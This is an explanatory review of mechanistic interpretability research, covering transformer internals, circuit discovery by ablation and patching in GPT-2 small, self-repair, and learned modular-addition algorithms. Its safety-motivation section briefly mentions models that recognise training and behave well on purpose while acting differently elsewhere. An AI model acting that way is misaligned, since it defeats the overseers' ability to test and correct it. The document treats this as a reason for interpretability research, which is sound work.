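# Explaining neural networks through circuits and natural-language descriptions: what has been achieved

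## Networks, circuits and descriptions

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior is determined by numbers called parameters. Engineers choose the network's general layout, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. Large language models have many billions of parameters. These are unlabeled, and an engineer who reads through them learns almost nothing about how the network gets from a question to an answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out how it does this.

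Researchers have produced two main kinds of explanation for neural networks. One is the circuit, a small set of a network's internal parts and the connections between them that is meant to account for one behaviour. The other is the description, a short statement in ordinary language of what a part responds to or does. Understanding either kind requires some knowledge of how a neural network works.

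### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a score for every token that might come next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, a prompt that other researchers have since used: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The answer alone doesn't show whether the network did the same or had memorised how such sentences end.

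The computation starts with a lookup table, the embedding, which turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in some large ones. From then on each position in the text has its own vector, and every layer of the network reads that vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the update at layer i is

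r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = e,

where e is the embedding, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) is the output of its MLP layer (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Everything here is addition, so no layer can simply overwrite what an earlier one wrote. The nearest it can come to deleting a vector is to add the same vector with the opposite sign, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

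Attention heads move information from one position to another. In the Dallas prompt the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", while the name of the city sits one position earlier, so at least one head has to carry something across: the city itself, perhaps, or "Texas", if an earlier layer has already got that far. At position p a head adds

h(p) = Σ_q A(p,q) · W_O W_V x(q),

where x(q) is the residual stream at position q. The matrix W_V extracts what the head copies, and W_O determines how the head writes it at the destination. The weights A(p,q) set how much comes from each position; the head gets them by comparing a "query" vector at p with a "key" vector at each q, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Where a head copies from is thus a separate matter from what it copies. The heads of a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up to a(i).

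The MLP layer, by contrast, works within a single position. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, puts it through a nonlinear function and arrives at one number, its activation. The layer then multiplies a vector belonging to that neuron by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Stripped of its matrix notation, the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is

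m = Σ_k h(k) · w(k) + b,

with h(k) the activation of neuron k, w(k) its vector and b a constant. Only h(k) depends on the text. Training has fixed w(k), so a given neuron always pushes the stream along the same line, and a different input changes only how hard it pushes and, where activations can be negative, which way. An older paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), put forward a reading of this formula that gave it its title: a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

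After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts these into probabilities. The final vector is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation. For example, if a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 3 at "is", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Austin" and 0.1 to the logit of "Dallas", the neuron raises the two logits by 1.5 and 0.3. This widens the gap between them by 1.2 and multiplies the odds of "Austin" against "Dallas" by about 3.3. This calculation covers only the neuron's direct effect. A neuron in an early layer also changes the inputs to every later head and neuron, and much of the difficulty of explaining a network comes from these indirect effects.

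### Two questions about one prompt

Researchers use "activation" to mean the number, or list of numbers, that any part of a network, not just a neuron, produces while processing an input. Activations change from prompt to prompt, while the parameters stay the same. Explaining what happens on the Dallas prompt therefore means explaining activations, and researchers can ask two different questions about them.

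A circuit explains which parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. For example, one group of units becomes active at "Dallas" and excites a second group connected with Texas. The word "capital" excites a third group, which favours the names of capital cities, and the Texas and capital groups together raise the logit of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues abbreviate this chain as Dallas → Texas, then Texas + capital → Austin. More formally, Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network's computation. Its nodes are single units, such as one neuron at one token position, and its edges are numbers that express how strongly one unit influences another. Sparsity matters because the whole network is trivially a correct diagram of itself. Researchers can test a proposed circuit's predictions by intervening on the network, for example by switching parts off (ablation)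 or copying in activations from a different prompt (patching).

A description says what a part of a network stands for across many texts, while a circuit shows the part's role in one task, and neither can be worked out from the other. Arora and colleagues studied the capital-city question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta whose neurons already had machine-written descriptions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 has the description *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*, which fits the circuit fairly well. Others fit less well. In the group of neurons that they labelled "say Austin", one has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. A reader given only the first of these descriptions would hardly guess that the neuron has anything to do with the capital of Texas. The wiring shows that the neuron favours "Austin"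 on this prompt, but not what else activates it.

A description ideally picks out a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture or a mention of Texas in a sentence. This working definition is loose, and Olah considers several alternatives in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). If a feature must be a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes in advance anything a network represents that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong, since cars are a real category and the mixture is arbitrary. Olah prefers to define features as whatever independent units a network's activations break down into, but he admits that this is fuzzy. Without a precise definition, there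 is no agreed list of true features against which anyone could mark a description right or wrong.

### Curves, wheels and cars

Circuit research began with image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights, whereas most interpretability work at the time sought a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations (often just to single neurons); weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

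Their most careful case study was of a family of neurons in an early layer that they called curve detectors. Each responds to a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels at one particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one of these neurons, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. The weights supported this account. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, arranged along the curve so that each matches the tangent at its point, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The researchers then used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They conceded that none of this rules out a rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons.

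A neuron further up the network responds to cars. Its weights from the previous layer favour wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. "Car" is the description, and "wheels below, windows above" is the circuit, or at least its last step. This kind of circuit describes weights, so it holds for any input image. Circuits in language models often apply more narrowly. In the definition that Arora and colleagues use, both the nodes and the connections may depend on the input, so the circuit for the Dallas prompt may differ from the one for a differently worded question about Texas.

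Elhage and colleagues extended this work to transformers the following year. Attention heads have no close counterpart in InceptionV1. The image work had also relied partly on individual neurons, whereas individual entries of the residual stream have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So they started with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they acknowledged that they had made far less progress on the neurons of language models than on attention heads.

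### Neurons with several meanings

This problem had already appeared in InceptionV1, where one neuron, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these had some subtle property in common, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets side by side. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

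A neuron with several meanings is awkward to describe, because an accurate description becomes a list. It causes more trouble in a circuit. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between meanings, and nobody can consider them one at a time. *Interpretability* (2021), a call for research proposals that Olah wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrates the problem with an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. This looks like bias. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron instead excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, and several other neurons overlap with both, it is much less clear what the auditor has found.

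There had been decent reasons to expect better. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with individual neurons, and the layer has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. In practice, according to Lindsey and colleagues, the neurons of language models are typically polysemantic, and the usual suspect is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. (The company Goodfire disputed the premise in 2026, arguing, as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports, that transformer neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed.)

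Polysemanticity became the central obstacle because the programme was meant to explain a network in the way a programmer works out unfamiliar software, by reading its code. A network accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by tabulating what it does with each. Software poses the same problem, but a programmer can read the code, which is short compared with the range of inputs it handles. To understand the code, however, the programmer must know what the variables mean. Olah compares a network's parameters to the compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its neurons or features to the variables. On this analogy, researchers faced with polysemantic neurons cannot divide the memory into meaningful pieces, and until they can, they cannot say what any single parameter means either.

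### The original ambition

Elhage and colleagues also used the comparison with software to describe their goal, which was to reverse engineer transformers much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. In the 2021 call for proposals, Olah suggested aspiring to understand one modern network completely, and gave three possible tests of success. Researchers might be able to explain every neuron, so that the explanations for one layer, combined with the weights, yield the explanations for the next. They might be able to explain every parameter. For example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector have to be positive at the bottom because cars have their wheels there. Or they might be able to rebuild the network by hand without looking at the original. He thought the work on curve detectors had roughly met all three tests for one small part of one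 network, and he estimated that InceptionV1 as a whole was about 30% reverse engineered, counted by neurons. He also remarked that the plan relied heavily on the assumption that people can understand every feature.

Researchers wanted this for safety reasons. Developers can test for the failures they anticipate and train the model out of them. Olah worried about failures that nobody thinks to test for, and about models that behave well in training but differently elsewhere. In the extreme case, a model recognises the training set-up and behaves well on purpose. Software engineers review code as well as testing it, to guard against unforeseen faults. To review a neural network in this way, someone must first recover the equivalent of its code. Elhage and colleagues also hoped to anticipate problems in models that did not yet exist.

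In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives a reason to start from single neurons even when the questions are about lying or manipulation. Researchers who search a network for a concept they already have in mind will tend to find it, whether or not the network uses it. His example is a layer that contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, but none yet for dogs. A simple classifier trained on that layer's activations will still pick out dogs very accurately, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer represents them. Claims built up from weights and features would not have this weakness. The essay also contains the boldest version of the ambition, which is to support statements such as "a model will never lie". No amount of sampling can establish such a statement, because it must hold for every possible input. Olah suggested that a complete list of a model's features might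 give researchers something finite to go through, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

Two of the leading teams have since moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a pivot at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributes the change partly to newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so seeing inside them has become more urgent.

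## Finding circuits by intervention

To test whether a network gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, researchers can interfere with the parts thought to represent Texas and see what happens to the answer. The same method can also find those parts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The model was small even then and the result is now old, but in late 2026 researchers were still trying out new methods on the circuit the paper found.

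### Two prompts that differ in one fact

The task is to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and a simple rule produces it: list the names so far, strike out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To measure how well GPT-2 small does this, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

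logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model rated the right name as more likely than the other 99.3% of the time. This measure ignores every word except the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, but much of the remainder presumably went to words such as "the" or "his", which don't show whether the model can tell Mary from John.

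The search also needs a second prompt that differs from the first only in the fact being studied. Replacing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to" flips the answer but keeps the grammar, the store and the expectation of a name. A part of the network that handles only these shared features behaves the same on both prompts, so swapping its activations between them changes nothing and the search excludes it. For most experiments, Wang and colleagues used a slightly different contrast, filling the same templates with three unrelated names so that no name occurs twice and there is no right answer.

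### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablating a part means replacing its output with something uninformative, and the choice of replacement matters. Zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, is simple, but zero is not a neutral value for most parts. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every sentence, later layers may depend on that vector as a constant, and zeroing the head then damages computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

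They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps what is constant. They averaged over the three-name sentences because some name always occurs twice in the original ones, so an average over those would have preserved the information they wanted to remove. Counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation, replaces the part's output with its output on one other prompt. The network then receives a value that it produces on some text, but the result depends on which prompt supplied the value, so researchers average the results over many prompts.

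These methods can give different answers about whether a part matters, and neither need be wrong. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example of a tiny transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained. It computes the share of characters so far that are "x", and it uses one of its connections only to get the tokens' positions. Because positions are the same on every input, counterfactual ablation leaves them intact and the connection looks useless. Zero ablation removes them, which makes the connection look essential. For the Mary and John task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation if one takes for granted that it will predict a name.

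Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, and a patched run in which one part's activation comes from the other prompt and everything after it proceeds as usual. Copying from the corrupt run into the clean one is called noising or counterfactual ablation, and copying in the other direction is called denoising. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noising shows which activations the behaviour needs, and denoising shows which are enough to restore it. The results can differ, for example when two heads each deliver the name independently. Noising either head alone then has no effect, but denoising either one alone restores the answer.

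The measured effect of a patch combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effects through later parts of the model. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. It measures how much a sender, such as a head in layer 7, influences one receiver, such as a head in layer 9. They first run the model on both prompts and store all activations. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt, freezing every other head at its original value but letting the MLP layers in between change, and record the receiver's resulting input. In a last run on the original prompt, they insert only that recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the answer. If it is the query of another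 head, the result shows how much the sender influences where that head attends.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly affect them, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on until they reached the names. The model computes in the opposite order, and that order is easier to follow.

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two of them still attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token in strings of random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning. The circuit also gets this position by a second route, in which previous-token heads record at "went" that "John" came just before it, and induction heads at the second "John" use this record to find "went". Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in their toy models, where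 they continue repeated sequences by raising the probability of B after A B … A. In this circuit, their output instead indicates the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

The four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), in layers 7 and 8, operate at the last word, "to". They direct about half their attention to the second "John" and copy information from it to the last word, where it enters the queries of later heads and makes them attend less to "John". This information could be the name itself or the position where it first occurred. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both were inverted. Inverting the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Inverting the name lowered it only to 1.77, and inverting both lowered it to −3.16.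 The model thus relies on both signals, but more on the position than on the name.

Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10, also at "to", produce the answer. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to into the output. To test this copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at many different names, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding, and checked which tokens scored highest. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads attend in the same way but write the opposite, lowering the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers hedge the model's predictions.

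In all, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. (The abstract on the conference website for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.)

| Class | Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | point back to the first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | point back to the first "John" via "went" |
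| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | "to" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | "to" | take over if the name movers are ablated |

If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

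### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) that of the circuit C on its own. The published gap between them is 0.46, so F(C) = 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and the circuit keeps 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%, of the full model's performance. Many later papers first subtract what remains when the entire network is ablated. In the notation of Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, this gives

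faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 that it does no better than nothing.

Wang and colleagues measured the 87% while ablating only attention heads and leaving every MLP layer running. Knocking out any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the layers after the first together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task on their own, and what the MLP layers contribute remained unknown.

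Faithfulness can also be high when a circuit leaves out half of what the model uses. Suppose a network contains two identical mechanisms side by side, either of which is enough. A circuit made of just one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for completeness, by which they mean that circuit and model should stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

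|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K. In the example, let K be the whole of the known mechanism. The circuit is then empty and fails, while the model carries on with the spare.

There are too many subsets to test them all. Randomly chosen subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, but a greedy search for the worst case found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, close to the full logit difference of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from several classes in no pattern that Wang and colleagues could interpret. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own strictest test. The completeness criterion was still useful for comparing circuits. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it would have been the better explanation on faithfulness alone. Testing random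 subsets was enough to show that this smaller circuit was missing something.

Other researchers use "completeness" for a simpler test, in which they ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. This tests only the case K = C. A circuit can pass it and still fail on some smaller subset, so completeness figures from different papers are often not comparable.

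### The greater-than circuit

The indirect-object circuit mostly moves information. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked in the same model for a circuit that calculates something, so they also had to explain the role of the MLP layers. Their prompts read "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Because there are so many right answers, they measured the total probability of the years after 32 minus the total probability of the others, instead of a difference between two logits. This score ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. The counterfactual prompts replace the starting year with 1701, so that a part of the model that normally favours years after 32 now favours almost all years.

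Path patching backwards from the logits identified MLP layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads. The heads attend to "32" and bring it to the end of the sentence, and layers 9, 10 and 11 raise the logits of the later years. Layer 8 acts mostly through the later MLP layers. Patching its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its path through those layers lowered it by 39%. No single neuron can do the comparison, because a neuron's output vector is fixed and cannot favour the years after 32 on one prompt and the years after 70 on the next. Added together, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 produce a rough version of the comparison.

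When everything outside the circuit received the 1701 prompts, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When the circuit received the 1701 prompts and the rest of the model received the normal ones, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model preferred years that were too early. Hanna and colleagues take this second result as proof that the circuit is necessary, though other papers would report it as completeness.

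The circuit also accounts for some of the model's behaviour on other prompts. It recovers 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for any two digits, and 88.9% on a prompt about price ranges. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts later years.

Removing two dimensions from the vectors that reach the MLP layers hardly changed performance, although the years lie in order along a curve in those dimensions. Such an ordering looks useful for comparing numbers. Erasing all the information about the year that a linear method could find in the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

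### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated. Someone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the model's main route to the answer hardly matters. Path patching the ablated model revealed eight backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly follow "John". The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one began to increase it.

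Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is at most part of the explanation. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect on the answer with the total effect of removing it. For most layers the total effect was smaller, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of input. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally suppress the favoured token suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

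Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, put the effect into a formula:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Say a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation has captured less than half of what the head was contributing. Across several families of models and ordinary text, they found such repair to be common, partial and very noisy from one token to the next. Some of it involves no other head or neuron at all. Layer normalisation divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size; removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so whatever is left gets scaled up. They attributed possibly 30% of the repair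 to this, and doubted that the phenomenon has a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that "repair" is a misleading word for it. An ablation is an on-off switch, so it cannot distinguish a spare part that starts up in an emergency from one that was pulling against the ablated part all along. They used a dial instead. In four larger models that judged statements true or false, they moved the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict gradually from their normal activation (λ = 1) to the one they would have on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of units further on. An emergency response would stay flat and then rise. For 68 of 81 units they found a line,

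E(λ) = own + γλ,

with γ fixed for each unit and usually negative, meaning that the unit opposes the neuron in normal operation and opposes it less as the signal fades. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that they could test this way fit the same law, all with negative γ. The negative name movers make good sense on this view, since they have less to subtract once the name movers are gone. The other three heads do not fit, and the bulk of the evidence comes from one kind of question, so the matter is not settled.

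This kind of opposition is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this can't explain the backup heads. Under either explanation, a small drop after an ablation does not show that a part was unimportant in the intact model.

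### The indirect-object circuit since 2022

Later work supports much of the circuit. Makou and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found consistent indirect-object circuits across Pythia models of different sizes. There is also a better explanation than hedging for the negative name movers. Ahmad and colleagues cite work by McDougall and colleagues on one such head, which lowers the score of any token that the model is already leaning towards, in any kind of text.

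The 87% has held up less well, because the score depends on how the circuit is tested. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis concerns particular connections between heads at particular words, so the most fitting test ablates every other connection. When Miller and colleagues did that, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. Using counterfactual instead of mean ablation lowered the scores, as did ignoring which words the circuit specifies. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a substantially higher figure than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Scores also varied enormously between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore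 poorly describe what the model does on a given sentence.

A single circuit also does not seem to cover every way of posing the task. Rai and colleagues varied the task, for instance by using three people instead of two or the passive instead of the active voice, and used an automated algorithm to search for a circuit for each version. They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version's sentences, and in the seventh, neither did.

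The size of the circuit also depends on the question. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. On its measure of the intervention's outcome, no single head of GPT-2 small scored above 0.073 and no pair scored above 0.466, but three heads were enough to reach 0.9. This result makes it hard to speak of a single number of heads that the task requires, though it does not refute the figure of 26, because the prompts, the intervention and the threshold are all different.

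Intervention has inherent limits. It can reveal only parts whose activations differ between the chosen prompts, and its results are not reliable evidence about sentences unlike those tested. Patching can also mislead when researchers patch one direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how such a direction can combine two unrelated directions. One tracks the information but has no effect on later layers, and the other affects the output but normally doesn't carry the information. Patching the combination changes the answer, even though the model doesn't use it for the task. Other researchers contest this criticism. Finally, a faithful circuit may not be the only possible one.

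Finally, showing that a head passes on information doesn't explain how the head computes it. Wang and colleagues could say what the S-inhibition heads attend to and what effect this has, but not what in the weights makes them attend there.

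## Complete explanations of very small networks

Researchers can sometimes trace almost all of a network's computation back to its weights when the network is small and its task is simple. The best-known case is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 50 + 80 gives 17 because 130 is 17 past a full turn. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the answers to these but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Memorisation can't explain this, so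 the network must have learned a general method.

The method starts with the embedding, which places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) with w = 2πk/113, so that adding one to a moves the point k/113 of the way round. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers then multiply the coordinates of a and b together and combine the products according to two identities from school trigonometry:

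cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The result is the position of the sum on each circle. Nothing further has to handle the wrap-around, since 130 and 17 are the same point. Finally, the output weights compare this position with that of every candidate answer c, using a third identity, and add up the five circles:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α(k) · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113),

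where α(k) is the weight of each frequency. With a = 50, b = 80 and c = 17, the difference a+b−c is exactly 113. Every cosine is then taken at a whole number of turns, 2πk, where it reaches its maximum of 1. No other candidate makes the difference a multiple of 113, so all the others score less on every circle.

On a single circle, a wrong candidate may score only slightly less than the right answer. At frequency 14, the candidate 25 scores 0.998 because it is eight steps away from the right answer, 17, and eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. The other frequencies rule it out. If all five frequencies count equally, 25 scores about 1.4 in total and 18, which is next to the right answer, scores about −2.0, while 17 scores 5.

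Nanda and colleagues checked each stage of this account. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, the embedding gives noticeable weight to six, and the later parts of the network use five of those. The matrix from the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies; the remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's size. The formula above explains 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency account for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

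They also tested the explanation by intervening on the network. Replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with the values that the formulas predict raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt performance, while removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing. This network improves without the parts that the explanation leaves out, whereas the indirect-object circuit did somewhat worse on its own than the full model. The explanation is still imperfect, since 79 neurons fit a single frequency less neatly, and it took a lot of manual work.

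Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers explain why accuracy on unseen pairs jumped late in training. Throughout training, they measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how well it would do without them. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was largely in place by 9,400, before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The jump came when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Someone tracking only accuracy would have thought the network had learned to add suddenly.

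### A second algorithm for the same task

It would be convenient if every network that learned this task learned it in this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that they don't. They trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the method just described, which they call the Clock. It depends on multiplying the two inputs, and attention makes that possible, because the attention weights depend on the input and multiply values that depend on it too. In one of their networks, the heads had to attend equally to every position. That network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then took the average of the two points, which is

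cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, or in other words which slice of a pizza it lies in. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and an MLP layer computes those easily. The logits on one circle come out as

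Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because when a and b lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums differ. The full network avoids this problem by using several circles, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the next. Zhong and colleagues therefore cut each network down to a single circle and looked at its mistakes. The suspected Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the suspected Pizza network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

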